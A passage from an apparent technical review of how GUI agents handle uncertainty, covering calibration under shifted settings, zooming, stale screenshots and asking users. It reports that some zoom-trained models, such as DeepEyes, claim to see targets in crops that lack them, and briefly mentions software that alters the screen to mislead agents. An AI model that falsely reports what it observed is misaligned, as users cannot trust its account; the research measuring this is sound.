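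When calibration and deployment used the same settings, average coverage on MMLU-Pro was 90.2%. When the models were calibrated with other settings and then deployed at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, with nothing else changed, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

For example, suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and calibration has set the answer set to include every answer above 0.15. All three answers are in the set. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, which leaves only the first answer in the set, even though the model has received no new information about the question.

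With other models, datasets and settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser found only mild losses of coverage, or even excess coverage, so a developer cannot correct for the effect with a fixed safety margin. One remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting that might be used and keep the most cautious threshold, but this protects only against the settings tested.

The study did not include clicks, but SafeGround is vulnerable to the same problem because its score depends on random sampling. At lower temperatures, the ten clicks bunch together and more of them pass a threshold set at a higher temperature. The score also gets worse at ranking, with its AUROC for Holo1.5-3B falling from 0.806 at a temperature of 1.0 to 0.682 at 0.3. Updating the model could change the scores more than either setting, so a developer should recalibrate after every update.

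### New applications and uneven protection

New software also breaks exchangeability, by changing the tasks. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), whose system *CORA* decides whether a phone agent should carry out each proposed action, list changes in the app, operating system, device, layout and language as causes. As a partial remedy, they give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the cases the agent will meet. If an app supplies 10% of the calibration examples but 30% of actual use, each of its examples gets a weight of 3.

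Weighting can correct the mix of familiar apps, but it cannot supply evidence about an app missing from the calibration set. It also won't help if a familiar app is redesigned, because the old examples show screens that no longer exist.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied CLIP and two similar networks that match images with labels. They calibrated the networks for 90% coverage on photographs, then tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage was still about 86%, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst class.

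The average did not reveal these failures because the networks did well on most sketches. The answer set contained the correct label at least 97% of the time when the top label was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. The classes with poor coverage were mostly those the networks often misidentified.

Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but it did not help on sketches. The thresholds that worked for photographs had almost no relation to those that sketches required, and results on photographs did not predict which classes would fail on sketches. Setting the thresholds again with labelled sketches raised the worst class's coverage to 75%, but to do this a developer would need labelled examples of every class in the new setting.

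The same averaging can make an overall error rate for clicks misleading. If 95% of an agent's accepted clicks are on text buttons and 1% of those miss, while 5% are on small icons and 40% of those miss, the overall error rate is just under 3%. A user who mostly works with small icons will see a much higher rate. Separate limits for text, icons and payment buttons would prevent this, but each would need its own calibration set. A 2% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 149 labelled clicks of each kind, and more if any of them miss.

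### Twenty steps in a row

All these limits apply to single clicks, but most tasks take many. If each of 20 clicks is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. For 50 clicks it is 36%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 clicks right, an agent needs 99.74% accuracy per click.

Errors within a task are rarely independent, since an unfamiliar icon may appear on several screens in a row. Even so, if each click has a 2% error rate, the chance that all 20 clicks are correct is at least 60%, because the chance of one or more errors is at most 20 × 2%, or 40%. The chance that all 20 are correct is also at most 98%, the chance that a given click is correct. If the errors are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, more tasks will finish without any.

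Dependence between examples also weakens the calibration, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes they are independent. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, each problem had 4.74 answers on average, and the errors within a problem had a correlation of 0.45. If 300 calibration clicks had the same average group size and correlation, they would carry about as much information as 112 independent clicks. At an observed error rate of about 10%, the upper bound would be nearly 16% instead of 13.3%. Feng, Du and colleagues therefore avoid splitting steps from one stretch of a task between calibration and testing. This makes the test fairer, but the steps within each stretch are still related.

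An agent's own mistakes can also take it outside the calibrated conditions. If it opens the wrong menu, the next screenshot may be one that never appears in a correct run. A calibration set made only from correct runs contains no such screens, so the error rate measured on it is little help in predicting how the agent will behave after its first mistake.

A wrong click does not always ruin the task, since the agent may notice that it opened the wrong menu and close it. The cost rule therefore suggests requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to undo. Demanding 99.74% confidence for every scroll would cause constant interruptions, and a task with 18 reversible clicks and two payments needs high confidence mainly for the payments. If each payment click is 99.5% likely to be right, there is at least a 99% chance that both are. Current thresholds are far from such rates, so Kumar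 and colleagues do not recommend automatic approval of high-confidence clicks in irreversible financial, medical or file-deletion tasks.

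## Does looking again correct a misreading?

An agent in doubt can zoom into part of the screen or take a new screenshot before deciding whether to click or ask the user. Zooming can recover detail lost when the provider shrank the image, and a new screenshot shows what has changed since the last one. Both take time, and neither helps if the agent ignores the result.

### When another look is worth its cost

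Suppose a wrong payment click has a penalty of 50 and asking the user has a penalty of 1. If the agent is 90% confident, clicking has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the agent should ask.

Now suppose a zoom costs 0.1 and has two possible results. In 80% of cases the closer view supports the click, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Clicking then costs 0.25 on average, so the agent clicks. In the other 20% confidence falls to 52%, and the agent asks. The expected cost is

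0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

which is half the cost of asking straight away.

The agent's average confidence after the zoom is still 90% (0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 52%). In this example, the zoom saves money by separating the cases where the agent can safely click from those where it should ask, not by making the original click more accurate. A real zoom may also help by revealing a better place to click.

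More generally, let *L* be the cost of a mistake, *c* the cost of asking and *z* the cost of looking. If confidence is *p* now and will be *p*′ after the look, the look is worthwhile when

min(*c*, (1 − *p*)*L*) − E[min(*c*, (1 − *p*′)*L*)] > *z*

The first term is the loss from the best choice now, and the second is the average loss from the best choice after looking. In the example, the difference is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, well above the 0.1 loss from zooming.

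Looking again helps only if it can change what the agent does. If a wrong scroll incurs a loss of only 2, the agent should scroll whether it is 52% or 99.5% confident. The average loss is 0.2 if it scrolls immediately and 0.3 if it zooms first.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's new confidence reflects what the closer view shows. If the agent became 99.5% confident in 80% of cases regardless of what the crop showed, its clicks in those cases would still be right only 90% of the time. The expected cost would then be 0.1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.3, more than four times the cost of asking.

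### Lost detail and blurred pixels

When a provider shrinks a screenshot, the program that runs the agent still has the full-size image and can send the area around an icon at full resolution.

Enlarging a blurred digit on a scanned receipt gives the model more pixels but no more information about whether the digit is a 3 or an 8, because the full-size screenshot is blurred too. Enlargement can still help with a small but sharp target by spreading it over more patches, as it did when GPT-6.1-Sol found the "Chip planner" icon. For the receipt, the agent needs a better source, such as the original file or a higher-resolution version of the picture, and should abstain if it can't get one.

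A developer can partly automate this distinction by comparing the size of the screenshot with that of the image the model received. If they are the same, resizing removed no detail, so a crop has none to restore.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, train a model, FaithTwI, to recognise when an image no longer shows the detail needed to answer a question. They blur the object the question asks about or cover it with a random patch from the same image, and keep the example only if another model confirms that the question has become unanswerable. The correct response is then to say that it can't be answered. In other examples they make the same edits to irrelevant parts of the image, so the model cannot treat every blurred area as a reason to decline.

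These questions made up only 7.5% of the data for reinforcement learning, but without them the score on HaloQuest, a test of hallucination, fell from 70.7% to 31.7%, and the score on VizWiz, whose photographs are often poor, fell from 57.1% to 40.3%. Accuracy on V* Bench, which tests fine detail in large photographs, barely changed without them (89.4% compared with 90.1%).

### Zooming when repeated clicks disagree

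On a screen, an agent could use disagreement among its own clicks to decide both whether to zoom and how far. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, do this without any extra training. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the same instruction eight times with random sampling. Each answer is a box around the supposed target. The program also records each answer's length-normalised token probability.
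2. The program measures how much each pair of boxes overlaps, as a share of the area the two boxes cover together. This is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. It adds the average overlap to the average token probability, which gives a score between 0 and 2.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the program picks the box that agrees with the most others and clicks its centre.
4. Otherwise, it crops the screenshot around the answers and enlarges the crop. The model answers once more, this time without random sampling, and the program converts the new position back to the full screen.

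To size the crop, the program first drops the two boxes furthest from the middle of the group. It then combines two variances: how much the centres of the remaining boxes differ, and how large the boxes are. The second term treats a quarter of a box's width or height as one standard deviation, so that

*σ*² = (variance of the centres) + (average of (box size / 4)²)

The program computes this separately for width and height. For one model, the crop extends 2.5 *σ* on each side of the average centre. The crop is always square and at least 512 pixels across.

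For example, suppose the boxes are 40 pixels wide and their centres have a horizontal standard deviation of 300 pixels, which is larger than the vertical one. Then *σ* is about 300 and the crop is about 1,500 pixels across. If the standard deviation is 20 pixels instead, the formula gives 112 pixels, so the program uses the minimum of 512.

The table shows the share of targets each model hit without and with the method.

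| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% → 41.0% | 87.2% → 91.4% |
| GUI-G²-7B | 48.7% → 61.4% | 93.6% → 93.8% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.0% → 61.8% | 94.0% → 94.9% |

The gains were large on the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, where shrinking removes the most detail, and small on ordinary screens. Accuracy on icons improved the most in relative terms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 6.6% of the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro without the method and 19.9% with it.

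Zooming in adds information that repeated attempts on the full screen cannot provide. At least one of eight full-screen clicks by UI-Venus-7B hit the target in 58.2% of the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, so even a perfect rule for choosing among those clicks would have scored below the 61.8% that the model achieved with zooming.

Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and the crop size separately for each model and benchmark. A developer working with new software would have to tune them again and may get a smaller gain.

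### How much the gate contributes

Zooming in on every screen can reduce accuracy and take much longer. Tang and colleagues tested DiMo-GUI, an earlier method that crops repeatedly whether or not the model is uncertain. On ScreenSpot-v2, it lowered accuracy from 81.84% to 77.20%, or about 59 more missed clicks, and increased the running time from 36 minutes to 6 hours and 43 minutes. They attribute the lost accuracy to easy cases, where cropping removes context the model was using. The size of the loss probably depends on the set-up, since their full comparison lists DiMo-GUI at 89.2% on the same benchmark.

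Their own method showed the same pattern on ScreenSpot-v2. When the threshold sent nearly every case to the zoom step, accuracy was lower than without zooming. A moderate threshold gave the best results for all three models they tried.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, however, choosing when to zoom hardly mattered. The table shows what happened with UI-Venus-7B as the threshold rose.

| Threshold | Cases zoomed | Accuracy of clicks accepted without zooming | Overall accuracy |
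|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46% | 70.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82.8% | 61.5% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 93.5% | 61.8% |

The score does identify the safer clicks, but the best setting zooms in on 97% of the screens, so most of the improvement on this benchmark comes from zooming rather than from deciding when to zoom. Sizing the crop by disagreement also added little. A fixed crop of 30% of the screen reached 61.35% accuracy, with about seven fewer correct clicks than the adaptive crop.

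At a threshold of 0.6, the eight answers agreed well enough to pass in more than half of the tasks, but nearly 30% of the resulting clicks missed. An agent that zooms only when its clicks disagree would never re-examine those misses. Zooming also failed in some of the cases where it was used. The failures that Tang and colleagues describe involve very small targets surrounded by similar icons.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to answer eight times before it can decide whether to look again. Basing that decision on a score from a single click, such as the entropy of the coordinate digits, would take much less.

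### Do models use what the zoom shows?

A zoom can correct a misreading only if the new image affects the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, using six open models that can zoom into photographs before answering questions. Whenever a model requested a crop, the researchers instead returned one of the same shape from a random part of the picture. They also ran each model without its zoom tool.

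The table gives accuracy on the 191 questions of V* Bench. Models could make at most 12 tool calls, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. In the last column, the researchers made the model answer when it reached the limit.

| Model | No zoom | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
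| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes zoomed about once per question and was equally accurate with real crops, random crops and no crops, so zooming did not improve its accuracy on this test. In one example, the researchers replaced a crop of a glove with random noise, and DeepEyes still described the glove's colour and texture. Thyme's result is less informative because Thyme zoomed on only about one question in ten.

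Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4% when misleading crops replaced the real ones, but this drop overstates how much the model gains from its crops. The model often detected that a crop did not show what it had requested and tried again. It averaged 6.5 calls per question instead of 1.1, and reached the limit in 59% of runs. When it had to answer, its accuracy was 73.0%, which is 18 points lower than with real crops and 11 points lower than with no zoom. The 18-point gap therefore reflects both the benefit of real crops and the harm from misleading ones.

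For an agent, Qwen's response to a wrong crop is the better one, because ending a run without an answer is a kind of abstention and may do less damage than a confident click on the wrong button. Obvious faults were also easier to recover from than plausible ones. When the researchers returned black images, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 61.8% of the questions correctly, in some cases by treating the image as a technical fault and relying on the original photograph.

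### Is doubt a good reason to zoom?

Wang, Peng and colleagues also measured the value of single crops. They read the probabilities of the answer options before and after each crop and computed the correct option's lead over the most probable wrong one. They compared the lead after the real crop with the lead after a random crop. If the correct option leads by 0.85 after the real crop and by 0.30 after the random one, the value of the real crop's content is 0.55.

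The table separates calls in which the correct option already had a lead of more than 0.95.

| Model | Calls with a lead above 0.95 | Average value of those crops | Average value of other crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 37% | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 21% | about 0 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | about 0 | 0.55 |

Qwen3-VL-8B made almost two thirds of its zoom calls when it already strongly favored the correct answer. Those crops changed almost nothing, but the others helped a great deal. This suggests that a model that zoomed only when uncertain could skip many calls and lose little accuracy.

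But an agent cannot compute the lead, because that requires the correct answer, and the lead does not measure the model's doubt. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.98 and the correct one 0.01, the lead is −0.97. The researchers would count that call among those in which a crop could help, although the model shows little doubt. A rule that crops only when the model's confidence is low would skip it. The audit does not separate confident mistakes from hesitant ones, so it cannot show how much of the benefit such a rule would keep.

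The value of a crop also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake means a loss of 50, raising the probability of being right from 97% to 99% reduces the expected loss by 1, even though the change looks negligible in the table.

It therefore makes sense for an agent to look again in some situations even when the model is confident. For example, it could always zoom in before a payment, or whenever the provider has shrunk the screenshot so much that the target covers less than one patch.

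Zooming raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* Bench by 6.9 points, and the researchers trace all of that net gain to the 21% of runs that they classify as using the tool well. The gain is concentrated in these runs partly because a run qualifies only if at least one crop was more helpful than a random one.

### Training models to zoom only when it helps

Many zooming models are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. The reward is the same whether the model got the answer from the crop or had already read it from the full picture. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes to study the effect of this reward. The model's accuracy on V* Bench without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the share of irrelevant crops that it described as containing the target rose from 51.7% to 100%.

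They also tested finished models by replacing the first crop with either a view of the target or a random crop that did not contain it. They then checked whether the model's next statement was true.

| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
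| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |

CodeV's developers rewarded it for zooming in on the right area, but it usually answered that a target was absent when it was present. Choosing the right crop and reading it correctly are therefore separate skills, and an agent needs both to correct a mistake by looking again.

FaithTwI proposed that models may learn to ignore crops because most training questions do not require them. Its training process therefore repeatedly compared the current model's accuracy on each question with and without the correct crop, and used the question only if the crop still improved accuracy by at least a set amount. A second reward favoured answering without a zoom when the model could do so reliably.

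The resulting model scored 90.1% on V* Bench, compared with 78.5% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On HR-Bench 8K, which uses even larger photographs, it answered 77.3% of questions correctly with the zoom tool and 71.5% without it.

FaithTwI's initial fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples did more than question selection to make it read its crops truthfully. Those examples included cases in which the first zoom misses the target and the model has to look elsewhere. Without the fine-tuning, the model judged only 51.9% of the crops correctly and claimed to see the target in 96.3% of those that lacked it. With neither question selection nor the second reward, it still judged 91.9% correctly.

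Two other methods concentrate on avoiding unnecessary zooms. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, had a large model answer every training question eight times with visual tools and eight times without. The difference in accuracy, Δ*S*, sets the reward for using a tool:

*R* = Δ*S* × exp(−2((*n* − *N*) / *N*)²)

Here *n* is the number of tool calls and *N* is the maximum allowed. If the large model is right seven times with tools and three times without, Δ*S* is 0.5 and using tools earns a reward. If it is right five times with tools and seven times without, Δ*S* is −0.25 and using them brings a penalty.

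Under this formula, the reward for a question that benefits from tools keeps growing until the model reaches the maximum number of calls, even if one look would have been enough. The scores also come from a 72-billion-parameter model, while the model being trained has 7 billion parameters and may need to zoom where the larger one does not. FaithTwI avoids this mismatch by testing the model being trained.

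In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model called AutoTool to indicate at the start of each reply whether it will zoom. A correct answer earns a bonus with or without zooming, provided the model does what it indicated. A wrong answer after zooming earns a penalty.

Without intervention, the model soon stopped zooming, because answering directly is easier. The researchers therefore adjusted the bonuses during the first 60 of the 80 training steps to keep zooming and answering directly about equally common. For example, if 70% of the replies zoomed, the weight on the bonus for zooming fell from 1.2 to 1.0, and the weight for answering directly rose to 1.4.

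AutoTool scored 90.1% on V* Bench, compared with 87.4% for DeepEyes, and zoomed less often on images with large objects. On one part of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, AutoTool took 7.2 minutes and DeepEyes took 13.1. The evidence for the penalty itself is weak, because removing it only lowered the V* Bench score to 89.5%, a difference of about one question.

### Looking in the wrong place

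A model may correctly decide to zoom in but choose the wrong area. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) reports that about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on V* Bench came from crops that did not show the necessary evidence, while in the rest the model had the evidence but still answered wrongly. This percentage is rough because the published accuracy implies only 23 errors, about 17 of them from bad crops.

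Judging by its token probabilities, the model was much less certain about where to look than about what to answer. Average entropy was 0.52 for the crop coordinates, 0.23 for the reasoning and 0.006 for the answer. Since about 12% of the answers were wrong, the model must have been nearly certain of many of its mistakes. A developer who measured only the answer's entropy would miss the uncertainty in the earlier steps.

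When the model is unusually uncertain about the coordinates for a zoom, the training method in *Learning Where to Look* returns to the point just before the zoom and has the model try other crops. A second model, given the correct answer, judges whether each crop contains sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence. This judgment affects only the tokens that specify the crop, so a good crop earns credit even if the model later reasons badly, and a lucky guess does not reinforce a useless crop.

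The new method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* Bench from 88.0% to 92.7%, while training only on final answers raised it to 90.1%. On HR-Bench 8K, the new method reached 80.8% and training only on final answers reached 77.8%. The new method's lead on V* Bench is only about five questions, but it also leads on HR-Bench 8K, by about 24 questions.

All of these training results come from photographs and similar images. A screen has many more near-identical targets, and its contents can change while the agent zooms.

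### When the screen has changed

Zooming into a stored screenshot shows the agent more detail, but only of the screen as it was when the screenshot was taken. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action in ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds and averaged 6.51 seconds, though ten tasks are too few for a precise average.

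A delay of this length matters even on a screen that changes fairly rarely. If something relevant changes once a minute on average, at random moments, the chance of a change within 6.51 seconds is about 10%, compared with less than 0.2% within a tenth of a second.

A program can shorten the gap between looking and clicking by taking another screenshot just before it clicks. Xu built this kind of check to defend against software that deliberately changes the screen while the agent is deciding. It compares the area around the click, the whole screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state, and blocks the click if they differ. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. It caught all 180 staged changes in which a new window or overlay appeared, with no false alarms, but missed almost all web page changes that did not alter the page's appearance.

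Real desktops may produce more false alarms than these tests did, because clocks, videos and advertisements change constantly. A program that blocks every click after a visible change would often stop unnecessarily. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of whether models understand changes on a desktop, gives a blinking cursor as an example of a visible change that does not matter.

Blocking the click is also not the only option. Chen and Wang, whose moving-balloon task appeared earlier, built a controller that checks the planned action against the newest screenshot and does one of three things:

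- It keeps the action if nothing relevant has changed.
- It updates the position or value if the action still makes sense, for example when a button has moved or a login code has expired and a new one has replaced it.
- It restarts the decision if the action itself is now wrong, for example when a trading signal has reversed.

Updating is much faster than starting over, because the agent does not have to work out the whole action again. The kind of update that fixed the balloon clicks also works when text changes. Across three tasks, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 0% to 99–100%. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the success rate rose from 0% to 69%.

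In a separate experiment, Chen and Wang gave an agent the same sequence of screenshots at the same times in two conditions. The agent succeeded in 96% of trials when the task waited for its response and in 29% when the task kept changing.

The age of a screenshot and the harm a mistake could do are better triggers for taking a new one than the agent's doubt, because the old image doesn't show later changes. An agent might take a new screenshot before every payment, and before any other click if the last screenshot is more than a few seconds old.

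A new screenshot still shows only part of what is happening on a computer. Several things may have changed since the previous one, and some may be unrelated to the agent's last click. Other changes are almost invisible. *Desktop-Delta Bench* points out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. To check that a file has been saved, an agent may have to take a new screenshot and zoom in on it.

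## When does asking the user help?

An agent can ask the user when taking a new screenshot or zooming in won't resolve the uncertainty, such as when two orders match a cancellation request or a scanner has blurred a digit. Asking usually takes more time and effort than looking, because the user has to stop what they are doing, work out what the agent means and reply. It also helps only if the user knows something that the agent can't find out for itself.

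### What a user can settle

Asking helps when only the user can resolve the uncertainty, such as which of two controls they meant. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a test of phone agents, includes an instruction to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that holds four. Looking again would confirm the count but wouldn't reveal what the user wants done with the extra note, so the agent should ask. But the agent has to see all four notes to know there is something to ask about. If the fourth is below the edge of the screen and the agent doesn't scroll, it will find no conflict and delete three notes.

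Asking the user about a blurred label is less useful. If the label is blurred only because the provider shrank the screenshot, the agent can zoom in instead. If it is blurred in the file itself, the user sees the same blur and can help only with information from elsewhere, such as a paper receipt or their memory of what they paid.

The user also decides whether to proceed, and asking for that decision can expose a misreading if the question states what the agent has read. For example, an agent might misread £13.50 as £43.50 and pick the £18.20 order as the cheapest of three. A user who remembers paying £13.50 has a chance to object if the agent asks "May I cancel the £18.20 order, the cheapest of the three?", but is likely to say yes to "May I cancel the order?"

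### OS-Kairos: a confidence score at every step

*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a phone agent to give each action a confidence score from 1 to 5. If the score is below a threshold, normally 4, the agent asks for help instead of acting.

To get training data, the researchers collected 1,000 instructions in English and Chinese for popular apps. They chose tasks that involved unclear instructions, pop-ups, missing permissions or steps that models often get wrong. The base model, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, proposed an action at each step on a real phone. GPT-4o, with help from text-recognition software, chose its own action for the same step and scored the base model's action against it. When the score was below 5, the program carried out GPT-4o's action so the task could continue. After checking the recordings, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on 80% of them.

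The scores therefore partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. If both models misread the same icon, the wrong action gets a high score unless the later check catches it. The position criterion is also lenient, since a click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded one.

The table shows the share of whole tasks completed.

| Test | Agent | Who answers | Tasks completed |
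|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tasks | Base model | Nobody | 14.3% |
| Recorded tasks | Base model fine-tuned on the correct actions | Nobody | 55.9% |
| Recorded tasks | OS-Kairos | The recorded correct action | 88.2% |
| 50 live tasks | Base model | Nobody | 26% |
| 50 live tasks | OS-Kairos | GPT-4o | 32% |
| 50 live tasks | OS-Kairos | A person | 70% |

The 88.2% result depends on perfect help, because the program substituted the correct action whenever the agent asked. The live test is smaller but more realistic. A person's help raised the number of completed tasks from 13 to 35, while GPT-4o's help raised it only to 16. Handing doubtful steps to GPT-4o achieved little because it was not much better at the tasks than the agent, completing 18 by itself.

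Cheng and colleagues don't report how often their agent asked for help, but their other figures allow an estimate. About 71% of its requests came at steps that needed help, 96% of the steps it took alone needed no help, and it chose correctly between asking and acting 87% of the time. These figures imply that it asked at about 37% of steps. (One of the published definitions is ambiguous, and the other reading gives 29%.) The recorded tasks average about five steps, so a user would have to step in about twice per task, which is a large part of the work.

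The agent can ask for help even more often in unfamiliar apps. In one example from Meta-GUI, a set of phone tasks unlike those the base model was trained on, it asked at nearly every step.

### VeriOS: classifying the situation before acting

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, use categories instead of a score. Their agent classifies the situation as normal or as one of four types they call untrustworthy: several valid choices, missing information, an anomaly such as a pop-up or a lost connection, and a sensitive action such as granting access to the user's location. The agent acts if the situation is normal; otherwise it asks the user a question and then acts on the answer.

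The data consist of 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktop computers and websites. Experts labelled each one with an instruction, the correct action and the type of situation. For the untrustworthy situations, crowd workers also wrote the question the agent should ask and the answer a person would give. Each screenshot provides two training examples. In one, the model names the situation and writes the question. In the other, it also receives the question and answer and produces the action.

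The next table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the version Wu and colleagues fine-tuned. It omits their versions with further reinforcement learning because the published totals for those don't match the results by category. The numbers of test screenshots are inferred from the published percentages.

| Situation | Test screenshots | Correct actions, original model | Correct actions, fine-tuned to ask |
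|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid choices | 42 | 9.5% | 45.2% |
| Missing information | 14 | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| Anomaly | 22 | 36.4% | 81.8% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| Normal | 82 | 61.0% | 69.5% |

Accuracy rose most in situations where the agent should ask. But it also rose by 8.5 points in normal situations, where no question is needed, so some of the improvement probably comes from the extra training rather than the answers. The answers can also be very direct. In one example, the prepared answer is to click "CLOSE", and the agent only has to find the button.

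These are single steps, so they don't show whether asking helps an agent finish a task. *ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that completed 77.2% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a widely used test, and chose the correct action on 69.0% of the VeriOS screenshots. These tests measured the two abilities separately, so they don't answer that question either.

Wu and colleagues don't report how often their agent asked the user for help. A perfect agent would ask for help on 105 of the 187 test screenshots (56%), which is probably far more often than ordinary use requires. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model classified 74.9% of the screenshots correctly. An agent with that accuracy could ask many needless questions on a phone where most screens are normal.

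### What the questions are about

Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, separate doubt about the screen from doubt about the user's wishes. Their phone agent, RecAgent, handles "perceptual uncertainty" and "decision uncertainty" in different ways. They use "perceptual uncertainty" to mean the difficulty of finding the relevant control in the list of dozens or hundreds that the agent receives, which is narrower than doubt about what an image shows.

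RecAgent deals with this by shortening the list. It keeps any control that matches the current step by keyword, by meaning or in a language model's judgement. In one example, the list shrinks from 47 controls to five. If an action fails, the agent goes back, removes the control it used from the list and tries another.

Shortening the list raised the number of correct actions on 62 crowded screens from 40 to 43. Keyword matching alone lowered the number to 33 because the filter sometimes removed the control the agent needed.

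RecAgent asks the user only about decisions, such as how sweet a coffee should be. Hao and colleagues give an example of this feature but don't test it, and they state that their benchmarks don't involve it. Their success rates therefore don't measure whether asking helps.

None of these studies shows that asking corrects misreadings:

- In *VeriOS*, none of the 105 test screenshots that call for a question belongs to a category for misreading. Missing information accounts for 14, several valid choices for 42, anomalies for 22 and sensitive actions for 27.
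- In *OS-Kairos*, some requests probably do concern misreadings, since the base model sometimes failed to find a control such as a filter button. The researchers group such failures with other steps that the model can't handle and give no separate count of requests about misreadings.
- In the work on RecAgent, the number of tested questions is zero.

The results show that these agents can learn to recognise a permission dialog, a pop-up or a gap in the instruction, all of which are apparent when the agent reads the screen correctly. They do not show that the agents know in general when they need help, because misreading one digit of a price produces none of these signs.

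Newer tests of asking have the same focus. *AmbiBench* sorts its phone tasks by how clear the instruction is. *MobileWorld* (2025) removes details from a complete instruction and gives the full goal, with some background, to a language model that plays the user. This simulated user must refuse questions that go beyond that information, so an agent that asked it for the text on a blurred label might well get no answer.

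### How often current agents ask

Recent agents seldom ask, even when they can't complete the task correctly without an answer. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 130 iPhone tasks in a simulator. The agents received screenshots and a log of the user's past activity. Some missing details, such as the user's usual restaurant, were in the log, but only a simulated user knew others, such as the size of tonight's party.

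Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only the user knew, but the seven agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. Claude Opus 5 asked most often but obtained only 44% of those details. It also completed the most tasks correctly (47.7%). Gemini 3.7 Flash asked least often and obtained 11% of the details.

Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it. In other cases it never treated the detail as a choice, for example when it booked a trip on the dates the app had already filled in. The agents asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. A visible obstacle seems to prompt questions more reliably than a missing detail that the agent has to notice.

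The researchers then told two of the models to identify unclear points and ask about them before starting.

| Model | Questions per task | User-only details obtained | Necessary questions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 → 1.37 | 26% → 85% | 60% → 43% | 39.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.21 → 0.84 | 21% → 69% | 71% → 61% | 26.2% → 35.4% |

This is good evidence that asking can help with whole tasks when the instruction leaves something out. Sonnet 5 sent the user about eight additional messages for each additional task it completed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task, since answering eight short questions is a small burden for avoiding a wrong flight booking but a large one for avoiding a wrong coffee order.

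Asking the user didn't help in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rephrased 74 web tasks. The agents read web pages through text tools, so the study tested asking but not visual perception. Of the 609 questions that nine models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements.

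When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the rephrased tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two benchmarks probably disagree because they contain different kinds of failure. Ning and colleagues deliberately removed details and made sure default values would rarely be right. In the web tasks, the most common reason for a lower score was that the agent attempted a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong. Asking what the user wants does little to prevent such errors, including misreadings.

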